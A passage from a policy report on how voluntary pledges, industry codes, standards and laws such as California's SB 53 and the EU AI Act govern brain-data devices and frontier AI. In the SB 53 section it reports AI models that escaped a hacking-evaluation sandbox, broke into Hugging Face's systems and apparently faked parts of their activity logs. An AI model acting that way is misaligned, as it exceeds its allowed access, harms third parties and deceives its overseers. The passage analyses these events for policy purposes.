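The data format is the most likely to spread without enforcement, though headband makers may prefer to make it hard for customers to take their recordings elsewhere. EMOTIV's free licence, for example, didn't let Guido Girardi export his recordings. A standard for responsible design would probably cost companies more to follow, but hospitals could encourage it by buying only devices that meet it. Governments can also give legal benefits to companies that follow standards, as the EU does.

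### The International Brain Initiative's tools

The International Brain Initiative, an alliance of large brain research programmes, is working on how researchers and companies should handle brain data. Its neuroethics working group has set out principles in a Brain Data Governance Framework. According to the Initiative's *Operationalizing Responsible AI Processing of Brain Data* (2026), members and outside experts met in Bavaria in July 2026 to turn these principles into practical guidance for clinicians, developers, ethics committees and others.

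The process followed a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give their views, see the rest of the group's answers and revise their own over several rounds. This can reveal where experts agree, but not whether a recommendation works in a laboratory. An operational toolkit is still in draft. The organisers planned to circulate a first draft to the working group in September 2026 and then hold a wider online consultation.

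In *New ‘Mind Your Mind’ guide to protecting brain data* (2026), the Initiative describes its completed guide for the public. The guide explains what neural data are and how people can protect their privacy when they use commercial devices, though readers can act on the advice only if companies give them a choice.

The Initiative doesn't appear to have published figures on how many laboratories or companies use the framework or the guide. The toolkit could spread faster, at least in publicly funded research, because some research programmes in the alliance fund laboratories and could require them to follow it.

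## Company pledges and industry codes

Research funders can make a voluntary guide a condition of a grant, but companies funded by sales don't face such conditions. When these companies accept common rules that no statute requires, they usually sign a joint pledge or follow their trade association's code. AI developers have signed several pledges since 2023, and researchers have scored how well they kept one of them. The chemical industry's code dates from 1989, so it provides better evidence of what happens to such promises over time.

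### How a pledge is meant to work

Companies in a distrusted industry share a reputation. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the whole chemical industry suffered for it. Industry polls found that most Americans didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so each company stood to gain if the others behaved better.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tests a theory that an industry code can influence how its members behave even if nobody can fine them. Chief executives can embarrass a careless member in a closed meeting, or the association can publish that member's name. Managers may come to accept the code's aims as their own. Members can also teach one another how to comply, which helps most when compliance saves money.

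Nash compared the environmental codes of American trade associations and found them only in industries that the public considered untrustworthy or unsafe. Makers of EEG headbands have not had a disaster like the Bhopal gas leak, so they have less reason to police one another.

The worst-behaved companies need not join a pledge, and the companies that do join may go unchecked. Suppose a privacy seal brings each headband maker that joins an extra $50,000 a year in profit, and a careless company would have to spend $200,000 a year to follow the rules. If nobody checks, the careless company joins, changes nothing and keeps the $50,000. The scheme then attracts companies that want to hide poor conduct, which economists call *adverse selection*. If auditors catch and expel every company that breaks the rules, the careless company stays out. Customers can then trust the seal, but the company treats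 its recordings as badly as before. It would change only if membership were worth more than $200,000 a year to it.

Expulsion from a trade association rarely does a company much harm. Nash points out that companies outside an association still get many of the benefits of its lobbying.

### Enforcement in AI soft law

The widest survey of voluntary AI rules is Gutierrez and Marchant's catalogue of 634 programmes. They tested each programme against more than 100 criteria and found that about two-thirds had no public enforcement mechanism. The programmes date from 2001 to 2019, with about 90% from 2017 to 2019, according to Tech Monitor.

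The catalogue covers soft law of every kind, so the two-thirds figure doesn't describe company pledges alone. Some organisations may also enforce their rules privately, while others may have a mechanism, such as a complaints committee, that they never use. Gutierrez (2021), in *Transitioning From Ideas to Action*, calls reliance on aligned incentives the most cited weakness of soft law. An organisation builds an enforcement mechanism only if it is convinced that enforcement serves its own interests, and many of the organisations behind the 634 programmes may never have been convinced.

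### Scoring the 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, label AI-generated images and audio, and protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

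In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. For each of the 16 companies, they searched for evidence in material the company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors.

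Companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average for that commitment as both 17% and 22.9%, but only 17% fits the scores they report for individual companies. Of the other results they highlight, the lowest was 34%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

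All 16 companies published what their models can do, which also helps advertise those models, but only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared safety information with the government.

The 53% average is slightly too high because half of the companies made no models that produce images or sound but still got full marks for labelling such material. Without those points, the average would be about 50%.

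In another respect the score may be too harsh, because it measures public disclosure. A company that guards its model weights well but publishes nothing about it scores zero, the same as one that leaves them unprotected. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, and publishing detailed security measures could help someone steal the weights. The 17% therefore measures what outsiders can confirm, and actual compliance could be much higher.

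The scores also don't show whether the pledge changed anything. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Peer pressure could explain the gap, but the six are also among the largest AI developers and can afford bigger safety teams. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signers' practices already fit the commitments better. If so, much of their compliance would have happened without the pledge.

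### The Seoul commitments

The next large pledge came at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more signed later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before a summit in Paris in February 2025. In it, the company would explain which risks it would consider intolerable and what it would do if a model came close to posing them.

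In March 2025, about a month after the deadline, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted published frameworks from 12 companies, or 60% of the signers. The quality varied. Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft, promised a revised version within three months and released it after six.

It is much harder to check whether a company follows its framework than whether it has published one. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, because it had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model weeks before publishing a detailed account of the safety tests. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments, and the companies that signed them had not given anyone authority to decide who was right.

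Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Any improvement since then may be due to that law, which makes the pledge's own effect harder to measure.

### Two pledges in the autumn of 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Each company agreed to adopt internal controls, have an independent auditor test them and set up a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

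*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the accord as a step towards a standard for self-regulation but finds that it leaves other questions about governing advanced AI unanswered. Rugaber and colleagues note that some of the companies had already taken or promised some of these measures, so the accord may add less than it seems to.

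*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, with dates in January for control standards and board reviews. The public will soon be able to check whether they met the first deadline. However, the companies will hire the auditors themselves, which gives auditors who want to keep their clients a reason to be lenient.

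The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which French President Emmanuel Macron launched on 9 November, has no deadlines. The first list of signers, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), included six governments and ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, with the United Kingdom, Japan and Sierra Leone added, and nine companies, with Sakana AI no longer included.

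*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Google and Meta had signed the White House accord six weeks earlier, so they don't object to every pledge. But when companies can choose between pledges, a large developer loses little by skipping any one of them.

The companies that signed in Paris promised to disclose their models' known risks and to be able to shut down models under their control. They also promised to support independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which lets each company decide when that applies. The text Canada published called for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. Other versions add "verification" to that list but don't specify who would do it. Stanciuc reports that the French safety group CeSIA considers the declaration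 too weak, and that the signers set no shared limits on risk.

The signers promised to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. The promise will matter only where such standards exist. By contrast, signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI helps a company show that it complies with an existing law.

### Voluntary and compulsory reporting of nanomaterials

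In the 2000s companies began selling products that contained engineered nanomaterials, particles so small that they can behave differently from the same substance in bulk. Governments knew little about their risks. Britain and the United States asked companies to report voluntarily what they were making, and France later made reporting compulsory.

Defra, Britain's environment department, opened its voluntary reporting scheme in September 2006 to gather evidence for deciding what controls the materials needed. By May 2008 it had received nine submissions, none of them in the latest quarter (Bergeson, 2008, *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme*). By the next quarterly report, the total had reached eleven, nine from industry and two from universities (CSEP Library, 2009).

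The American scheme, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched in January 2008, attracted more companies but still missed most of the market. Environmental Defense Fund's *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data* (2009) reports that, after almost a year, submissions covered less than 10% of the more than 1,000 nanomaterials that the EPA thought were probably in commercial production. The Fund is a campaign group that had wanted compulsory reporting since 2005, but the numbers come from the EPA's interim report. Only four companies agreed to the additional part of the scheme that involved developing new safety data.

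France has required annual declarations since 2013 from companies that make, import or distribute at least 100 grams of a nanomaterial a year.

| Scheme | Status | What companies submitted |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, from 2006 | Voluntary | 11 submissions in about two years |
| United States, from 2008 | Voluntary | Data on less than 10% of the materials probably on the market, after almost a year |
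| France, from 2013 | Compulsory | About 3,400 declarations in the first year and more than 10,000 in the second |

These numbers exaggerate the difference. In France, an importer and a distributor may both declare the same material, and the British scheme asked for safety data, which take more work to assemble than a declaration of quantity and use. France also started several years later, when more products were on the market. But duplication and timing can hardly explain a gap between eleven submissions and several thousand, since the two economies are similar in size.

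The French penalties are small, at most €3,000 plus €300 for each day of delay. Companies may comply partly because a missing declaration is easy to notice. A supplier must give its declaration number to its business customers, who need it for their own declarations. Although the declarations were mandatory, France's health and safety agency, ANSES, later found that many lacked usable details of the particles' size and shape, which it needed to assess the risks.

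A company that reported voluntarily risked giving a regulator grounds to restrict its product, while competitors that didn't report avoided that risk. A headband maker that volunteered details of how it reuses recordings would be at the same disadvantage. Compulsory reporting removes this disadvantage because competitors have to report too.

The American scheme helped prepare a binding rule. According to EPA (2015), the voluntary submissions had shown the agency which data were missing, and it already had the legal power to demand them. The agency proposed compulsory reporting that year and adopted a final rule in 2017, eight years after the interim report. Arguably, though, the EPA could have used that power from the start, and the voluntary scheme gave it a reason to wait.

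### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry created Responsible Care in 1989, after public confidence in it had collapsed. Its trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, made the programme a condition of membership. Members had to follow six codes containing more than 100 management practices, on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. The codes required a company to keep reducing its waste but didn't specify by how much, so it could comply by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices.

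Each company assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the result, but nobody outside the company had to check it. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". By the time of King and Lenox's study, the association had not expelled any member for breaking the codes.

King and Lenox could test the programme because federal law required chemical plants to report their toxic emissions, whether or not their owners were members. They used reports from 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, for 1987 to 1996. They gave more weight to more toxic chemicals, then estimated normal emissions for a plant of a given size in its part of the industry. A plant that emitted more than this counted as dirty for its type. Adjusting for size prevented large plants from looking worse merely because they produced more.

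Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to be members, as the theory of adverse selection predicts. So were large companies and those with well-known names, which had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. In the main analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members. In a stricter analysis of whether companies changed after joining or leaving, the difference was not statistically significant. Few companies joined or left during those years, so this analysis could easily have missed an effect in either direction. King and Lenox found no sign that the programme improved members' performance, but given this uncertainty they hesitate to say that it made performance worse.

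The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Without the comparison with non-members, a chemical company could have mistakenly cited this large, real improvement as proof that the code worked.

The comparison has its own weaknesses. Members may have reported their emissions more honestly, which would make them look dirtier. The programme may also have pushed non-members to improve by drawing attention to them, which would make it look less effective when the two groups were compared. The codes also cover more than emissions. The economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later estimated that membership raised a plant's toxic pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants, but in a separate study they found that it substantially reduced accidents. A company has its own reasons to prevent an explosion, which can destroy its plant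 and kill its staff, whereas much of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people.

### What outside audits changed

The association reformed the programme in the 2000s. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative responded to the research that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new compulsory security programme included third-party checks. From 2005 the association also required members to have independent auditors certify their management systems. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credited his and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving the programme.

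The audits stopped companies from simply grading themselves. They did not guarantee that a company's emissions would fall, because auditors examine whether it has procedures for setting and reviewing goals, and it can still set modest ones.

There is less evidence on the audits' effects than on the programme's first decade. The association's published figures show that members' emissions and injuries have fallen, but emissions were falling across the industry before the audits began. To credit the audits, researchers would have to show that members improved more than similar non-members after 2005. King reports that successful self-regulation programmes tend to have impartial checks, often by third parties. This is a reason to expect audits to help, though industries that accept them may also have been readier to change.

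### Whether a threat of law makes pledges work

According to King's article, effective programmes also face pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation. The best example is American nuclear power. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, nuclear plant operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who considers the institute highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The institute could turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees calls a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice gave the commission its assessment of a member, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

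The nuclear industry also had fewer companies than the chemical industry, and they competed less because governments regulated their business, so a safe operator had little reason to fear a cheaper rival. One case can't show how much of the success was due to the threat.

Chemical companies faced a threat too, because they expected tighter regulation after Bhopal. But new laws would have covered the whole industry, so each company could leave the effort to others. The nuclear regulator, by contrast, could close one operator's plant and leave the rest running. A threat seems to work much better when it targets only the company that misbehaves.

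The results from Responsible Care leave open whether the threat of regulation reduced emissions. Members and non-members both faced that threat, so it may have led both to cut their emissions, and comparing the two groups can't detect a shared effect.

The evidence from nanomaterials is similar. Most companies didn't report under the voluntary American scheme, even though campaigners were calling for compulsory reporting before it began and the EPA already had the power to require it. The companies may have expected the agency not to act soon, and it didn't require reporting until 2017. A government's legal power to act is therefore not enough to make a threat of regulation credible.

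Researchers could also use the AI pledges to test whether pledges depend on the threat of regulation. The companies that signed in 2023 said they would keep their commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. The Biden administration issued a binding executive order on AI that October, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Wang and colleagues found their 53% using evidence from before the revocation, when companies had some reason to expect federal rules. Researchers could score the same companies again on later evidence. A sharp fall would support the view that pledges depend on this threat, although companies might also have changed what they publish for other reasons.

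The 2026 accord began with a weaker threat of federal legislation. Its text says "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law, but Duball reports that Trump continues to oppose federal legislation and that Congress is at an impasse. If all six companies hire demanding auditors and fix the problems they find, the accord will be evidence that a pledge can work with little prospect of a federal statute, but not that it can work without any law. Duball also reports that OpenAI faces a class action over a breach of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and that Anthropic has warned investors of unpredictable legal claims. The risk of such claims gives a company a reason to welcome an auditor even if it had not signed the accord at the White House.

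Law can also support a pledge by requiring companies to report what they do. King and Lenox could discover that Responsible Care's members were doing no better than other companies only because federal law required companies to report toxic emissions. Headband makers publish nothing comparable about the recordings they keep, sell or delete, so researchers could not test a joint privacy pledge in the same way.

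## When voluntary rules acquire legal force

A law that requires companies to report their conduct helps outsiders check whether they keep a pledge, but the pledge stays voluntary. Other laws attach consequences to breaking or following a voluntary text, which makes it a mixed instrument. For example, a company may be sued for breaking its own privacy policy, or may satisfy a regulator more easily by following an industry standard.

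| How a text gains force | Who writes it | Who can enforce it | What a company loses by staying outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer law treats a broken promise as deception | The company | Consumer protection authorities, and customers in some places | Some customers' trust, but it has no promise to break |
| A statute makes a company publish a safety framework and follow it | The company, on topics the statute lists | In California, the attorney general | It can't legally stay outside |
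| EU law accepts a technical standard as evidence of compliance | Standards bodies, at the European Commission's request | Authorities that enforce the underlying law | The presumption that its product complies |
| EU law gives weight to a code of practice or conduct | Appointed experts or a trade association | The Commission for AI models; monitoring bodies and data protection authorities for personal data | An easier way to show compliance |
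| A funder, journal or public buyer makes a code a condition | Usually a profession or standards body | The organisation that set the condition | The grant, publication or contract |
| A court uses a professional standard to judge negligence | The profession | The injured person | A defence |
| A regulator issues guidance or supervises a trial | The regulator | The regulator, under existing law | Early notice of the regulator's views |

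### Broken promises as deception

US law forbids deceptive business practices. To win a case, the FTC has to show that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to their decisions. It doesn't have to show that any other law required what the company promised. Neurable, for instance, offers to delete customers' data as a courtesy. If it kept advertising that offer while ignoring deletion requests, the FTC could call the offer deceptive.

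The FTC brought such a case against Flo Health, whose app tracks menstrual cycles. Flo had promised to keep users' health data private but passed information about them to analytics companies, including Facebook and Google. The 2021 settlement included no fine, but it required Flo to get consent before sharing health data and to submit to an independent privacy review. The FTC also accused Flo of breaking the rules of Privacy Shield, a scheme under which American companies publicly promised to follow European data principles. Joining was voluntary, but once Flo had joined, the FTC could hold it to the rules.

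The FTC can challenge claims about what a product does in the same way. In 2016 the maker of the Lumosity brain-training games paid $2 million after the FTC accused it of advertising mental benefits without adequate evidence. The FTC could also ask a headband maker for evidence that its focus score measures focus, even though the FDA doesn't check this before the headband is sold.

The penalty for a first broken promise is often small, but the FTC's orders usually last 20 years and carry fines for violations. Facebook settled a privacy case in 2012 without a fine, then paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking the resulting order.

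The FTC is investigating AI developers under its consumer protection powers. In October 2026 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each, covering security incidents, marketing materials and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *Scoop*). News of the investigation came a day after companies signed the White House accord (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). The accord has no enforcement mechanism, but if a company falsely told customers that it followed the accord, the FTC could allege deception. The agency would have to show that the claim mattered to customers, which is probably harder for a promise about board committees than for one about the privacy of customers' conversations.

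Under a 2005 EU consumer directive, a company can be found to have misled customers if it advertises that it follows a code of conduct and then breaks it. The commitment must be firm and verifiable, so a headband maker could be liable for breaking a promise to delete data within 30 days, but probably not for failing to "respect mental privacy".

### Safety frameworks that companies must follow

A company can avoid deception law by promising nothing. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, removed that option for the largest AI developers when it took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and then follow it. The statute defines these as risks that could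 contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

The statute lists ten topics for the framework, such as how the company decides that a model is dangerous and how it protects unreleased model weights. The company decides what its framework says about each one. It can also change the framework if it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for even the smallest company with these duties.

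The first public accusation under California's new AI safety law came within weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" cybersecurity risk level in its own framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have them in place. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for a model that could also work independently for long periods. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure that kind of independence. The attorney general's office wouldn't say whether it was investigating.

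A more serious test of SB 53 came in the summer. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack with their usual safety filters off when the models escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The law requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. At a hearing on 10 August, a state emergency official said this incident "did not meet the threshold", according to the news site Mission Local.

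Most of the reportable categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. Another covers models that deceive their developer to escape its controls, except in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains the state's position partly by this exception. That reading is open to dispute, because OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, not deception. A report by METR and Redwood Research, published after the hearing, found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. Even if the exception did not apply, the state would have to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk.

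An incident that a company needn't report may still involve a breach of the company's framework, which the attorney general can pursue separately. He opened an investigation into the Hugging Face incident and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says the department's wider monitoring covers compliance with "California laws", so SB 53 may not be the only statute at issue. He doesn't appear to have announced a penalty under SB 53. The chair of the Assembly's privacy committee said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

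Part of the reason is that SB 53 requires no audits. An earlier version would have required yearly outside audits, according to a bill analysis by the California Assembly, but legislators removed the requirement. In September 2026 the governor signed two laws that create a certification scheme for independent verification organisations and a state register of AI auditors. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a state report that November recommended going further, with the state setting baseline standards itself, making independent testing compulsory and having the power to order an emergency shutdown. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI has also asked California to toughen SB 53.

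New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's financial regulator will be able to write detailed rules, a power that California's agency largely lacks. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that legislators have already cut the act's maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. They also adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident, so an escape like the one at OpenAI might go unreported in New York too, despite the shorter deadline.

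### Harmonised standards

EU product laws often state a goal and leave the engineering to standards bodies. The AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to be accurate and secure but doesn't give error rates or encryption methods. The process has four steps:

1. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write a standard.
2. Their committees, which include many company engineers, draft it and national standards bodies vote on it.
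3. The Commission checks the result and lists it in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a *harmonised standard*.
4. Authorities must then presume that a product that follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers.

The presumption can be rebutted, and a company may comply in another way if it can prove that its method works. Makers of medical devices already use such a standard, ISO 14971, for risk management. A company that does not follow it must persuade an assessor that its own method of finding and reducing risks meets the legal requirements.

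Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply in December 2027, a developer can assess its own emotion recognition system only if it fully follows the relevant harmonised standards. Otherwise, it must pay an independent body to do the assessment. The same applies if the standards don't exist yet, so delays in drafting them could also force companies that are willing to follow them to pay for outside assessments.

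### The EU code of practice for AI models

Providers of general-purpose AI models have had legal duties under the AI Act since August 2025. No harmonised standards existed for these models, so the Act provided for a code of practice as a temporary substitute. Independent experts appointed by the Commission drafted the code with comments from about a thousand participants. It has chapters on transparency, copyright and, for the most capable models, safety and security.

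In August 2025, the Commission listed 26 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticised the copyright rules. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the list.

Although Meta refused to sign the code, it must still show by other means that it complies with the Act, and the Commission has warned companies in this position to expect more requests for information. Signing doesn't give a company the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard, but the Commission must take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

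The Commission has been able to fine these developers only since August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before fining a company, it must send the company its preliminary findings and hear the reply, so four months is too short to judge how strictly it will enforce the rules, and the list of signers shows only who has signed.

### GDPR codes of conduct

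The GDPR lets a trade association write a code that explains what the regulation requires in its industry. A data protection authority must approve the code. If the code covers several countries, the board of European data protection authorities must also give an opinion. Companies then choose whether to join, and an accredited body monitors the private companies that do. That body can suspend or exclude a member that breaks the code, and the data protection authority keeps its power to fine.

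Uptake has been poor. By the end of 2024, more than six years after the GDPR began to apply, authorities had approved only three codes for use across the EU, along with some national ones. Two are for cloud computing companies. The third is for companies that run clinical research for others, and some of these companies may handle EEG recordings.

Approval is slow, and the monitoring body costs money. If monitoring cost €300,000 a year, two hundred cloud companies could share it for €1,500 each, but ten headband makers would have to pay €30,000 each. In return they would get only evidence that an authority must consider, not a presumption that they comply. A company that expects no inspection has even less reason to join, which may explain why the GDPR's codes have attracted less interest than the AI code. The Commission supervises a few very large AI developers, and each can expect scrutiny.

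### Funders, journals and public buyers

A funder can turn guidance into a contractual duty, as NIH does with data-sharing plans. Journals can also impose requirements without a contract. In 2005 the editors of leading medical journals began refusing to publish trials that researchers had not entered in a public registry, and they could check for a registration number before publication. Between May and October of that year, the number of trials on ClinicalTrials.gov rose by 73%, from 13,153 to 22,714. There was no comparison group, but such a sudden rise around the editors' deadline is hard to explain without the new policy.

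Public buyers can make similar demands. The World Wide Web Consortium's accessibility guidelines are not legally binding on their own, but US federal agencies must generally buy software and websites that meet them. A supplier that ignores the guidelines can still sell to private customers but risks losing federal contracts.

California is using its purchasing in the same way for AI. In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), the governor told his administration in March 2026 to make sure its AI purchases protect civil rights and privacy. Public hospitals could do the same when they buy brain devices, but this would not cover headbands that companies sell directly to consumers.

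### Professional standards in negligence cases

Courts sometimes judge a person's care by the standards of their profession. In a leading English case, John Bolam broke both hip sockets in 1954 during electroconvulsive therapy, which uses a device to pass a current through the brain and cause a seizure. His doctor had not given him a muscle relaxant, and doctors at the time disagreed about whether to use one. The judge told the jury in 1957 that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts, and Bolam lost the case.

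A professional guideline can therefore protect a doctor who follows it and count against one who doesn't, but it isn't conclusive. English courts have since held that they can reject a professional opinion that has no logical basis. In the 1932 American case *The T.J. Hooper*, the court held tugboat owners liable for not having working radios to receive storm warnings, although few tugs carried them. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an entire industry can lag behind what is prudent.

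Voluntary standards are most useful as evidence of carelessness when the injury is physical. Someone burned by a stimulation headset can show her injury and point to a safety standard the maker ignored. Someone whose EEG recordings leaked may have no loss to show yet, and American federal courts often dismiss claims that rest only on a risk of future misuse. A professional standard for storing recordings would help her show carelessness, but she would still need to show a loss that the court recognizes.

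### Guidance and supervised trials

Regulators also write texts that are not directly binding but show how they will apply the law. The UK's data protection authority, now called the Information Commission, is preparing guidance on neurotechnology. LaCasse reports that the Commission has been using a government-funded project to consult companies and the public, to understand the technology before writing formal guidance. Robert McCombe, an adviser at the Commission, hopes this will give companies certainty about privacy rules.

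The guidance won't change the law, but a company that ignores it will find it harder to persuade the Commission that it took its duties seriously. Some British codes have more force. For instance, courts must take the statutory code on children's data into account when it is relevant, because Parliament gave it special status.

Guidance can also be slow to produce. In 2023 the authority hoped to finish its neurotechnology guidance by 2025, but it now plans to publish a draft for consultation in early 2027.

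A *regulatory sandbox* lets a company test a product under a regulator's supervision. In *We're at neurotechnology's regulatory frontier*, Pintarelli argues for sandboxes and pilots because regulators can adapt the rules as evidence arrives. Under the EU's AI Act, authorities can't fine a company for breaking the Act in a sandbox if it follows the agreed plan and their guidance in good faith, but the company remains liable for any harm to others. A regulator could use a sandbox to test, for example, whether customers understand a consent screen for brain recordings. Because participation is voluntary, regulators learn least about companies that have something to hide.

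### Objections to letting others write the rules

Critics object that these arrangements let an industry write its own law. SB 53 openly has each developer draft the framework that the state will hold it to. The White House accord could have the same result if the FTC ever enforced it as a promise to consumers. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* cites reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, circulated the first version of the accord's commitments.

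In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend letting AI companies design their own safety practices while the state checks their claims. They argue that the companies hold much of the relevant expertise, that legislators who write detailed rules too early may entrench bad ones, and that this approach produces evidence for better laws later. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly considers compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

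That defence depends on the checking, which is the weakest part of California's system. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI chose to let METR and Redwood Research investigate, but limited them to 18 days of activity, although it had detected irregular behaviour weeks before then. The two evaluators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. OpenAI later fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with outside evaluators. SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or responsible colleagues, but its own list of recipients doesn't include outside evaluators. Compulsory independent testing, which California has recommended, would answer much of this objection if the company couldn't choose what the testers see.

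Standards bodies raise a problem of democratic control because nobody elects their committees, and a large company can pay engineers to attend years of meetings more easily than a patients' group can. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law, yet people often had to pay to read them. In 2024 the court ruled that the public interest required the Commission to give access to several toy safety standards.

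Defenders answer that elected legislators set the goals, that the Commission can refuse to list a standard, that governments and the European Parliament can object to one, and that companies remain free to comply in other ways. This is a good answer for the insulation on an electrode cable, but it is less convincing for how often an emotion detector may be wrong about someone, because engineers have no special authority to decide what error rate is fair. Small companies are also not really free to depart from a standard if they would then have to pay for an outside assessment.

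Binding companies to their promises may also encourage them to promise less. In its dispute with the Midas Project, OpenAI had more room to argue because its framework was ambiguous. KQED cites the Future of Life Institute's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain dangers. SB 53 allows such changes if the company publishes and justifies them. The timing of the changes doesn't show that SB 53 caused them, because competition between the companies could also explain them.

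Legislators can reduce the incentive to be vague by specifying what a promise must contain. Ziosi and colleagues treat the right level of detail in AI frameworks as a question that California still has to settle, and New York's regulator will be able to settle it by rule. The right level of detail is easier to determine for brain recordings than for catastrophic risk. A statute could require every headband maker to publish how many days it keeps recordings and to delete them by then. A company could still choose ten years, but customers could compare that period with its competitors', and an inspector could check whether the company had kept to it.

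## One case tested against every instrument

In November 2026 the magazine Science reported that Interaxon, the Canadian company that makes the Muse headband, had trained a brain foundation model on about 50,000 hours of customers' EEG recordings without explicitly telling them. The article resulted from a year-long investigation, the Pulitzer Center's *The Global Harvesting of Brain Data*.

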